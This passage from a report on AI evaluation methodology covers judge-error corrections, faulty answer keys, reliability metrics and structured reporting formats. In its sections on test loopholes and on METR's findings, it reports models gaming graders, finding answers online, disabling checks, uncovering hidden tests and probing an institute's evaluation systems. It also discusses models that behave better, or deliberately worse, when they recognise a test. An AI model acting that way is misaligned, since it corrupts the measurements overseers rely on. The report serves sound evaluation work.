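typical error = √(bias² + SE²)

In this example, increasing the number of items from 50 to 10,000 reduces the typical error from 10.2 points to 8.0. Adding more items without correcting the rule won't reduce it below 8.

### Judges that make mistakes

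An LLM judge can fail right answers and pass wrong ones. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and let θ be the true share of right answers. On average, the judge will report

reported score = 0.95θ + 0.10(1 − θ) = 0.10 + 0.85θ

If it reports 30%, the true figure is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 23.5%. This is an example of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general form:

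θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the reported score, q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong (its specificity).

The same judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. It would give a score of 10% to a model that got everything wrong and 95% to a model that got everything right. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true score is 66.7%.

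A judge's errors shrink the gaps between models' scores but keep their order if the error rates are the same for every model, and they can reverse the order if the judge is more lenient with one model's style. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%, and the judge passes 95% of each model's right answers. If it also passes 10% of A's wrong answers and 25% of B's, A's reported score is 61% and B's is 63.5%.

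Evaluators don't usually know a judge's error rates, so they have to estimate them from answers that people have graded as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that allows for this:

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The judge alone grades n answers. People also grade m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right ones, to see how the judge does on each.

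If the judge grades 1,000 answers and people grade 100 of each kind, the corrected score of 23.5% has a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval from about 17% to 30%, or 16% to 29% after an adjustment for small samples. An evaluator who ignored the judge's mistakes would report 30% with an interval from 27% to 33%, which is narrower but does not contain the true value. Without more human grading, the standard error of the corrected score would not fall below 2.8 points even if the judge graded a million answers.

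The choice of answers for people to grade also affects the standard error. Most of this model's answers are wrong, so the estimate depends heavily on how often the judge passes wrong answers. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the human grading, which here means grading about 154 wrong answers and 46 right ones. This lowers the standard error from 3.2 to 2.9 points without any extra grading.

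Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two models' replies. GPT-4.1-mini judged six models. Its uncorrected win rates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide because only a tenth of the human votes were used to check the judge.

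The correction amplifies errors when the judge is poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a judge passes 60% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the correction divides by only 0.15, so an error of one point in the reported score becomes an error of nearly seven points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply in such cases.

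### Prediction-powered inference

The Network suggests another technique, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need separate error rates. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator subtracts their average grade from the judge's average on the same sample. The evaluator then subtracts this difference from the judge's average on the remaining answers.

For example, the judge passes 30% of 1,000 answers. On another 200 answers, it passes 60 and people pass 47, so its pass rate is 6.5 points too high. The corrected score is again 23.5%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. With only the 200 human grades, the standard error would have been 3.0 points. Using the judge reduces the standard error as much as adding about 85 human grades would, which is useful but perhaps less than people expect from a judge that agrees with humans 91% of the time.

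A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

θ = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The software picks the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Prediction-powered inference can go wrong if the human-graded answers come from a different model than the one being evaluated. Suppose people graded answers from an older model that was right half the time. The judge would have passed 52.5% of those answers, which is only 2.5 points too many. Subtracting 2.5 from the new model's 30% gives 27.5%, which is still 4 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right figure, because the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers haven't changed. But if the judge is more lenient with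 the new model's style, this correction also fails. Having people grade a fresh sample from each model is safest.

Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. Lee and colleagues compared their correction with having people grade the same number of answers. A judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must be correct at least 85% of the time on both before it can do better than the people alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

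All these methods treat the human grades as correct. If people disagree about what counts as a good answer, the evaluator needs a rule for settling disagreements first.

The AAIMES Network tells evaluators to compare the judge with people on a representative sample and to check it for bias. It also suggests using several judges or grading guides and measuring how well they agree. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since two judges may make the same mistakes. In its post on reporting, the Network adds that evaluators should disclose how far people audited the automatic scores, and gives the example of a judge that counts refusals and misclassifies them in one direction. If a report gave both of the judge's error rates and the number of answers people had graded, readers could make the correction themselves.

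### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can be wrong even if the judge applies it correctly. τ-bench tests customer service agents that talk to a simulated customer and change bookings in a database. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the other 26 tasks and checked what difference the exclusion made.

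On the corrected set, the agents' accuracy rose significantly, and so did the match between their confidence and their results, for almost every agent. The better match makes sense, because an agent that solves a task and says it is 95% sure looks overconfident if its answer is wrongly marked incorrect. A perfect agent marked incorrect on all 24 faulty tasks would have scored 52% and seemed very overconfident.

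But the agents did not reliably become more consistent across runs. A faulty key often gives the same verdict every time, so an agent that always succeeded would be marked as always failing, which is just as consistent. A wrong key can therefore badly distort the measured success rate while barely changing measured consistency. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to warn evaluators about this in its guidance on debugging.

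Wrong answers in a benchmark's key usually lower scores, and they lower strong models' scores most because more of those models' correct answers are marked wrong. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect model will score 95%. A score of 99% should arouse suspicion, because the model has probably been exposed to the faulty answers.

The Network asks evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs to catch problems missed in a first look at the items. Failed runs are a good place to find correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, but they won't reveal wrong answers marked correct, so evaluators should also check some successful runs. The Network wants them to document any faults they find.

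### Loopholes in the test

Agents can also get a high score without doing the task, in which case the score doesn't measure what the evaluator wanted to measure. In 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests for such cases. NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or could have known better.

NIST's report on the search describes two main types. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test. Agents in Cybench have to break into a computer system to find a secret string, but GPT-5 found the string in online walkthroughs three times and o3 did so once. In grader gaming, the agent passes the scoring software's check without solving the problem. One CVE-Bench task required agents to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw in its software. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data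 until it stopped responding, and the scoring software counted this as a success.

Successful exploits of loopholes were fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though failed attempts were much more common. How much they distort a score depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by means such as disabling a check in the code, which would add about one point to its score. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found ways around the same few. A model that exploited three of them every time would gain 20 points. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended gets a lower score than one that exploits a loophole.

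UK AISI tested five more recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

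To prevent cheating, the Network recommends isolating the test environment and switching off internet access unless the task needs it. To catch any cheating that still happens, it suggests scanning the transcripts with a language model. This scanner is another LLM judge, so evaluators should check it against human labels too. CAISI had people confirm every successful case it reported, which removes false alarms but can't find cases the tool missed. It therefore presents its counts as the number detected, not the total.

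NIST encourages evaluators to publish transcripts, or a representative part of them. Those who can't should at least say how they configured the runs and how they looked for cheating. A report of no cheating is weak evidence if the evaluators didn't look for it, or if the scanner they used would have missed half the cases.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if the prompt suggests that it is being tested, for example through an unlikely story or an obviously fake company. Real users' requests rarely contain such clues, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. This matters most in tests of how a model tends to behave, since a model that recognises a test of honesty might be more honest than usual. It can also affect tests of ability, if a model does worse on purpose.

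Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. The Network asks evaluators to report this with the results and discuss how it might affect them. Evaluators can also compare these runs with the rest. Suppose a model lies in 17 of the 340 runs in which it doesn't mention a test, and in none of the 60 in which it does. If its behaviour were the same in both groups, the chance of no lies in 60 runs would be about 5%. That is some evidence that awareness matters, but the runs may differ in other ways, since the least realistic scenarios are also most likely to arouse suspicion. It would be better to rewrite the same scenarios without the clues that suggest a test, and compare the results.

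A model can also recognise a test without saying so. The Network says there is no established way to measure this yet, so evaluators who find no stated awareness should not conclude that the model was unaware.

### Agents that succeed on different tasks each time

An unbiased score can still mislead people about whether they can rely on an agent. For example, two agents that each complete 60% of their tasks may not be equally reliable.

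| | Agent A always completes 6 tasks in 10 and never the other 4 | Agent B has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that five runs of a random task all succeed | 60% | 8% |
| Chance that at least one of the five succeeds | 60% | 99% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent A's owner can plan around its failures, but B may be more useful when it is easy to tell which attempt worked.

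The last row uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues. If pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t, its outcome consistency is the average of (2pₜ − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the study, which fall into four groups:

| Property | Metrics |
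|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Success after tool failures, changes in data format, and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right); Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules; how serious the harm is when it does |

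The researchers' comment to NIST drew on 14 models, and the published paper covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so the variation between attempts came mainly from sources such as batching.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool failures well but varied a lot in how they handled rewording.

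These results should be read with caution because the study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and GPT-4o judged the safety metrics. The study also used only 26 τ-bench tasks. If an agent always completed 70% of such tasks and always failed the rest, an estimate of its generalized accuracy from 26 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, and repeating the runs would not reduce it.

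Five runs also make erratic agents look steadier than they are. With K runs per task, the formula overstates consistency by an average of 4p(1 − p)/K on each task. Agent B's true consistency is 0.04, but five runs would typically give 0.23. Using K − 1 when estimating the variance would remove this bias. (Readers found a separate mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, which the authors acknowledge in the published version.)

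With one run per task, the formula gives exactly 1 for every agent, so adding more tasks cannot distinguish agent A from agent B. This is the best argument for the Princeton researchers' proposal that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement. If extra runs only improved precision, an evaluator with enough tasks could reasonably skip them.

Repeated runs are expensive. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 attempts, before the evaluator adds reworded instructions or simulated failures. Running every task once and a random 40 of them four more times would take only 325 attempts. That would give a rougher estimate of consistency, but still enough to tell A from B. The researchers say that reliability matters less when a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect. NIST could therefore require some repeated runs for unsupervised agents and let the evaluator choose how many.

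### Disclosing an error that nobody can measure

Evaluators can correct for a judge's mistakes if they have enough human grades. They often can't quantify a model's undetected cheating or its unspoken awareness that it is being tested, but they can still name the problem, say which way it probably moves the score, and run a sensitivity check, which shows how much the result changes under different assumptions.

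| Possible error | Likely direction | Sensitivity check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with uncertain error rates | Raises low scores, lowers high ones | Correct the score using the best and worst plausible rates |
| Doubtful answer keys | Usually lowers scores | Score again without the doubtful items, for every model |
| Undetected cheating | Raises scores | Assume that the scanner missed as many cases as it found |
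| Awareness of the test | Usually makes behaviour look better | Remove the clues and run again |

Suppose the evaluator knows that the judge that produced the 30% score passes somewhere between 5% and 15% of wrong answers. The corrected score is 27.8% if the rate is 5% and 18.8% if it is 15%. If both scores would lead to the same decision, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. Otherwise, more human grading would be worth the money.

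Stating the direction of an error helps even without a range for its size. AISI tested its cheating monitor on cases that people had found by hand and concluded that the monitor might miss some cheating, so it describes its published rates as lower bounds. Readers can conclude that cheating was at least as common as reported, but not that a model with a lower published rate cheats less than another, because the monitor may have missed more of that model's cases.

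How cheating is scored can affect a result far more than sampling error does. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported that METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model on the same harness. In some cases the model used its early submissions to uncover hidden tests.

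METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. The lower figure may be too low, because the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, and the higher one is almost certainly too high. METR published both but considers neither a reliable measure of what the model can do, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

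## Structured reports and what they must contain

METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol make sense only alongside its explanation of how each one counts cheating. People often leave out such explanations when they copy scores into leaderboards and slides. For example, two evaluators published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for LLaMA 65B, and it took some investigation to establish that they had used different harnesses.

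A structured report has set fields, so readers can compare results and notice what an evaluator left out. Several groups have designed formats for these reports since 2025, but they disagree about which fields to include and how many to require.

### Four documents that are easy to confuse

A model card describes a model, including its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Researchers proposed the format in 2019, but companies now use the name loosely. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that "model card", "system card" and "safety card" can all refer to the long reports that companies publish with a new model, which usually include evaluation results.

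A benchmark card describes a test independently of the models evaluated on it. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard card because people struggle to choose among the many benchmarks and may misuse or misinterpret the one they pick.

*JudgeArena* (2026) presents software for tests in which an LLM judge picks the better of two answers. For each run, the software saves a run record, or run log, made up of four files: the full configuration, the judge's verdict on every pair, the overall results, and a description of the software versions. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes similar records for the judge itself, covering its purpose, model, final prompts, and how its output becomes a score.

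An evaluation report draws on all of these and adds the evaluator's reasoning. The railway that is choosing a chatbot could end up with all four documents:

| Document | Question it answers | The railway's version |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What is this model, and what is it for? | The developer's description of the model behind each chatbot |
| Benchmark card | What does this test measure, and how? | A description of the 300 questions about journey times |
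| Run log | What happened in this run? | Every prompt, reply and score, with the settings |
| Evaluation report | What did the evaluator want to know, and what do the results show? | An explanation of which chatbot answers better, and how sure the evaluator is |

The log might contain 3,000 replies but no record of why the railway chose those questions. If the report gives only the final percentages, readers can't check how the evaluator graded the reply "2 hours and 25 minutes".

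### Every Eval Ever

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for results from any source, including harness logs, leaderboards and papers. Each run gets one JSON file, which both people and programs can read. The format is closer to a run log than to a full report. By May 2026, the accompanying public database held more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 different formats.

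The source block records whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. It also records whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor.

The model block gives the model's name and developer. It also gives the hosted service the evaluator used or, if the model ran on the evaluator's own machine, the name and version of the software that ran it.

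The settings block covers temperature, the number of samples and similar choices. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the format leaves it blank instead of assuming a default, so an unknown temperature can't be mistaken for a temperature of zero.

The results block contains the score and the details needed to interpret it: whether lower is better, what type of number it is, and its possible range. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures how often a model writes something toxic, but poor if it measures how often a program works. The block also has optional fields for standard errors and confidence intervals.

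Even a familiar metric can have several versions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(L/N)

Here L is the total prediction error over the text and N is the text's length, which some evaluators count in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, with the same L. The two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word. Someone who compared one model's perplexity per token with another's per word could easily misjudge which model is better.

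The last block is optional and links to a second file with the results for each item. That file can hold the prompt, the reply, the reference answer and the score, or the whole sequence of messages and tool calls if the model was working as an agent.

Batzner and colleagues require a valid record to include only identifying details, its creation time, the source, the harness, the model, and at least one result with its dataset, metric and score. The temperature, test date and uncertainty are optional. Some required entries can be "unknown", such as the harness version in a record of GPT-4o's HELM scores.

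This tolerance is deliberate, since a stricter format would have excluded many existing results. The format also allows conflicting results, so both LLaMA 65B scores can stay in the database as valid records, each with the name of its harness. The maintainers don't rule on which is correct. Nobody edits a record after the maintainers accept it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record, and the old one remains with a link to its replacement.

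### Converting old logs

Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, because few evaluators would retype their old results into a new common format. The HELM converter assembles a record from at least four separate files. The lm-evaluation-harness converter has to reverse one entry, because the harness stores whether higher is better and the common format stores whether lower is better. The Inspect converter also keeps the name and prompt template of any LLM judge, if the log contains them.

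Validation software checks that the required fields are present and contain the right type of data, but it can't check whether the entries are true.

If a log from lm-evaluation-harness has no score for an item, the converter enters a score of zero and marks the answer wrong. This silent default is risky, although the format avoids such defaults for settings. The converter keeps the original scoring data, so a careful analyst could find these cases.

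### Evaluation Cards

Every Eval Ever stores results but mostly leaves readers to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a website that combines Every Eval Ever's records with benchmark cards and information about models. Several people worked on both projects.

Reuel and colleagues began with a preregistered literature review. They found 748 candidate papers, kept 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, and extracted 730 recommendations. They sorted these into five categories: design, preparation, execution, what happens to the evaluation afterwards, and reporting. They also interviewed a dozen people who carry out evaluations or use the results.

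The website covers only some of the recommendations. It leaves out most decisions that evaluators make before a run, because evaluators rarely publish them, but it does have a field for a link to a preregistered plan.

Every score on the site has a path with up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH:

| Level | What it is | Entry for this score |
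|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that includes the benchmark | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The claim is about accuracy on one part of MATH-500, in a collection run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so it is much narrower than "99.4% on MATH" suggests.

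The path doesn't include the settings, so readers can't use it to explain every difference between scores. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5's score on MATH-500 is 98.9% from Artificial Analysis and 84.7% from another website. Readers would have to check the underlying records to find out why these scores differ, and the records may not contain the reason.

The software builds these paths in three steps. First, it splits each record into single scores. The HELM record for GPT-4o contains five benchmark scores, including 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, and their average of 63.4%. The software labels the average as a summary to keep it out of rankings of benchmark results. Next, it matches names, so that "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" counts as a version of GPT-4o. Finally, it attaches the benchmark card to each score.

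A mismatch can also arise at the last step, when the software attaches a benchmark card to the results. In another of the paper's examples, the AI company Writer reports that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.8434 on GPQA-Diamond, or 167 correct answers out of 198. The attached card describes the full GPQA set and lists 448 questions. A reader who used 448 to calculate a 95% interval would get a margin of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.1.

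Matching names is also hard. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of names by hand and found that the software had matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks correctly. If these errors were independent, only about two thirds of combinations of model, metric and benchmark would have all three matched correctly. The share of scores with all three correct may be higher, because popular benchmarks are probably easier to match and have more results.

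### Four signals and two ways to read them

The website calculates four signals to help people judge a score:

| Signal | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark card lists |
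| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations |

These checks are rough. A record can pass the reproducibility check without including the prompt, although prompts have caused some of the largest differences between published scores. The 5% threshold ignores sample size, so two lucky answers on the 30 questions of AIME'24 are enough to trigger a warning. A gap between 80% and 83% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions triggers no warning, even though it is almost certainly not due to luck.

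Readers can choose between two modes. Research mode lists the missing fields and the differences in set-up. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators and others who need a quick answer. It rewords the reproducibility warning as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This wording is easier to understand but not quite accurate, because the software looked for the temperature and reply length, not the prompt.

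Reuel and colleagues give no grades and set no pass mark. They worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that someone filled in the fields.

### STREAM

A company that says its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon needs stronger evidence than one that advertises a mathematics score. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use it to write a report, and outsiders can use it to score one. It has six groups of criteria:

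| Group | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger that the test relates to, results that would show the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample item with a response |
| Test and grading | The number and type of items, how the grading criteria came about, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the techniques for getting the model's best performance |
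| Results | Averages or maximums, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the test, or why a human comparison was not feasible and what the developer used instead |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, expected performance of near-future models, time allowed for review before release, and notable disagreements |

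The criteria on interpretation go furthest beyond the other formats. If a developer states that a score above some level would show a dangerous ability, readers can hold it to that statement when its next model exceeds that level. If the developer also states how much time was allowed for review, readers can tell whether staff had two weeks or one evening.

The details of the test matter because developers often adapt existing benchmarks. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, it changed the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change would compare o3's score with results from an easier test.

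STREAM assesses only the reporting. A developer could meet every criterion with a clear and honest description of a bad test.

### Three shorter formats

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is one of three other formats with confusingly similar names but different purposes. It is a questionnaire for describing an evaluation method, with 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional. They cover who made the evaluation, what it measures, how its data are organised, how it works and how reliable it is. The completed examples describe the benchmarks ImageNet, HumanEval and MT-Bench, so an Eval Factsheet is essentially a benchmark card.

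Bordes and colleagues treat uncertainty as part of reliability and recommend confidence intervals or standard deviations from repeated runs, but none of their three examples contains either. The MT-Bench factsheet describes some useful checks, though, such as swapping the order of two answers to see whether the judge favours one position.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page summary of a model's results, which the developer would write at release and display wherever people get the model. It lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested, then gives one table of results for abilities and another for safety. Each row gives the benchmark, the metric and two scores, one from a "zero-shot" prompt, which has no worked examples, and one from any other style of prompt.

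The zero-shot column is meant to make models comparable, but developers often don't have zero-shot scores. Dhar and colleagues made a card for OLMo 2, an unusually open model, and found these scores for only three of the nine ability benchmarks. The model's safety result was a single average over six datasets. The card has no field for uncertainty or the number of items, so a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than noise.

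*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) covers systems that work in several steps, such as a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Evaluators would have to provide the prompts, the judge's configuration, a snapshot of the documents the system searched, and a record of the intermediate steps. Suppose the railway's chatbot looks up the current timetable. After the timetable changes in December, nobody can repeat an October test without a copy of the old timetable, even with the same model and questions.

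| Format | Main purpose | What it requires | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Support a claim about a dangerous ability | All applicable criteria in six groups | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Eval Factsheets | Explain an evaluation method | The mandatory part of 27 questions | Recommended under reliability |
| EvalCards | Summarise a model's results for users | Ability or risk, benchmark, metric and scores | No field |
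| ReproEvalCard | Let others repeat a test of a multi-step system | Prompts, judge set-up, document snapshot, intermediate steps | Covers how the evaluator controlled randomness |
| Every Eval Ever | Store results from many sources | Source, harness, model and score | Optional |

An organisation may need more than one kind of structured report. An EvalCard would help a small business shortlist three models, but it would be of little use to a regulator who doubts one of the scores.

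### Who has an interest in the result

The AAIMES Network's post on reporting has a shorter list that applies to any evaluation. Evaluators should at least give:

- the intent of the test and the situations it applies to
- the method
- the model or system and its settings
- the limitations, including statistical uncertainty
- any potential conflicts of interest

The post recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the system's developer or deployer. Most of the other formats cover this in little detail or not at all. Every Eval Ever has a field for the relationship but offers only broad categories, and STREAM's checklist has no question about it.

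Broad categories can hide an evaluator's interest in the result. An outside laboratory counts as a third party even if the developer paid for the test and could veto publication, and so does a competitor. Writer, which tested Kimi K2 Thinking, sells its own language models, but its record lists it only as a third party. That competing interest is no reason to distrust the score, but some readers would want to know about it. A few sentences on who paid, who provided access, and who could change or block the report would cover most cases.

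### Permissive or strict

Batzner, Reuel and their colleagues chose permissive formats, which accept whatever information exists. Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier forms and checklists never caught on widely because they made people write the same things again. A permissive format can also include old results whose authors have moved on to other work. However, an evaluator can leave out the temperature, the prompt and the uncertainty and still have a valid record. Many do, and most of the optional fields in these databases are empty.

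Strict formats such as STREAM make it much harder to leave something out by accident or without readers noticing, but they take more work. A test with an automatic grader and a human baseline has to meet 23 criteria, though the five on interpretation can be answered once for a whole set of tests. A developer with three biological tests would therefore need 59 answers, which seems reasonable for a claim about weapons. A developer with 40 ordinary benchmarks would need 725, and would probably stop publishing some of the results.

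A report can also fill in every field but disclose little. For example, a developer can write "standard techniques" in the elicitation field and satisfy a hurried checker. Dhar and colleagues call this kind of minimal disclosure "compliance washing", and the AAIMES Network warns that rigid templates may encourage gaming.

The AAIMES Network suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to the system's risk and potential impact, which seems right. Blanks are acceptable in a chatbot leaderboard as long as they are visible, but a report that justifies releasing a possibly dangerous model should explain any it contains. STREAM's rule for human baselines is a good compromise, since it lets developers skip the baseline if they say why. Evaluators could apply the same rule to every important field, since "we ran the test once because of the expense" takes a few seconds to write and is far more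 useful than a blank.

### A completed report

The railway's report could fit on a page. In this invented version, the evaluator decided that 75 questions were too few for the final test, so they used all 300 and tuned the prompt on other enquiries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose the model that will answer passengers' typed questions about journey times |
| Construct | Working out journey times from a timetable in the prompt |
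| Models | Model A (4 August 2026) and model B (1 September 2026), each through its developer's own service, 12–14 October 2026 |
| Settings | Same prompt for both; default temperature and reasoning effort; replies of up to 2,000 tokens |
| Items | 300 random enquiries from last year, after removing duplicates; 60 others for tuning the prompt |
| Scoring | A program checks the time to the minute. Two people read 200 replies and found two right answers marked wrong, one from each model |
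| Scores | A: 81.2% (95% interval 77.4% to 85.0%). B: 86.4% (83.1% to 89.7%). Five trials per item |
| Difference | B leads by 5.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.8, paired by item) |
| Refusals | A: 12 of 1,500 replies. B: 3 of 1,500. Counted as wrong |
| Slow replies | A: 9. B: 31. Counted as wrong; without them, B leads by 6.5 points |
| Changes to the plan | The program first rejected answers such as "2 h 25". The evaluator fixed this after seeing the scores, which were 79.0% for A and 84.8% for B |
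| Limits | English only; no cancelled trains, fares or spoken questions. Both scores are probably about a point too low because of the scoring program |
| Conclusion | B is more accurate on questions like these. The test did not compare costs |
| Conflicts of interest | The railway ran and paid for the test. B's developer gave it £2,000 of free use. Neither developer saw the questions or the report before publication |
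| Materials | The plan, prompt, code and ten sample questions are public. The railway is keeping the other questions for future tests |

A converter could take the models, settings and scores from the harness's log. The evaluator would have to write the purpose, the changes to the plan, the limitations and the conflicts of interest by hand, which might take an hour.

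## What audits of published evaluations find

Few published evaluations are as complete as the railway's one-page report. Several groups have checked what evaluators disclose, and all found large gaps, though some of these gaps come from how the auditors collected their data.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

In the largest audit, Reuel and colleagues ran their website's four automatic checks on the whole Evaluation Cards database as it stood in June 2026. Thirty organisations had contributed 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results covered 50,461 different combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

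At least one of the settings in the reproducibility check was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum reply length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits on the run were always missing. The median benchmark had entries for three of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%). Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party.

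### Blanks that come from the data collection

The database contains only what its contributors and converters collected. If a developer publishes a score in an announcement and the temperature in an appendix, a contributor who copies only the score leaves the temperature blank. The guide for developers on the Evaluation Cards website nevertheless treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made", which is unfair to a developer who published the detail elsewhere.

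The documentation figure depends heavily on which benchmarks had a benchmark card. Software writes these cards from papers and online repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 scores, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% for the rest. Since most benchmarks had no card, the median benchmark was bound to score badly, though it may have been well documented in a paper that the software had not processed.

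The 96.5% figure has also fallen as the database has grown. Evaluation Cards' home page, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reports that 78% of 134,652 combinations lack at least one setting. If the check is the same and the earlier results are still included, about 67% of the added results lack at least one setting. Evaluators are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a few months, so the new results probably came from sources that record more settings.

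Reuel and colleagues also compared developer and third-party records for 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained 0.0%. They conclude that developers report their settings even less often than independent testers do. This may be true, but a figure of exactly zero suggests that the records may be missing settings that developers did publish. OpenAI, for example, has published a harness that shows its default temperature. Third-party results can come from harness logs, which store the settings automatically, whereas someone probably copied most of the developers' scores from announcements.

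An auditor could check 200 randomly chosen blank fields against the original documents. This would estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how often the original document also omits the setting.

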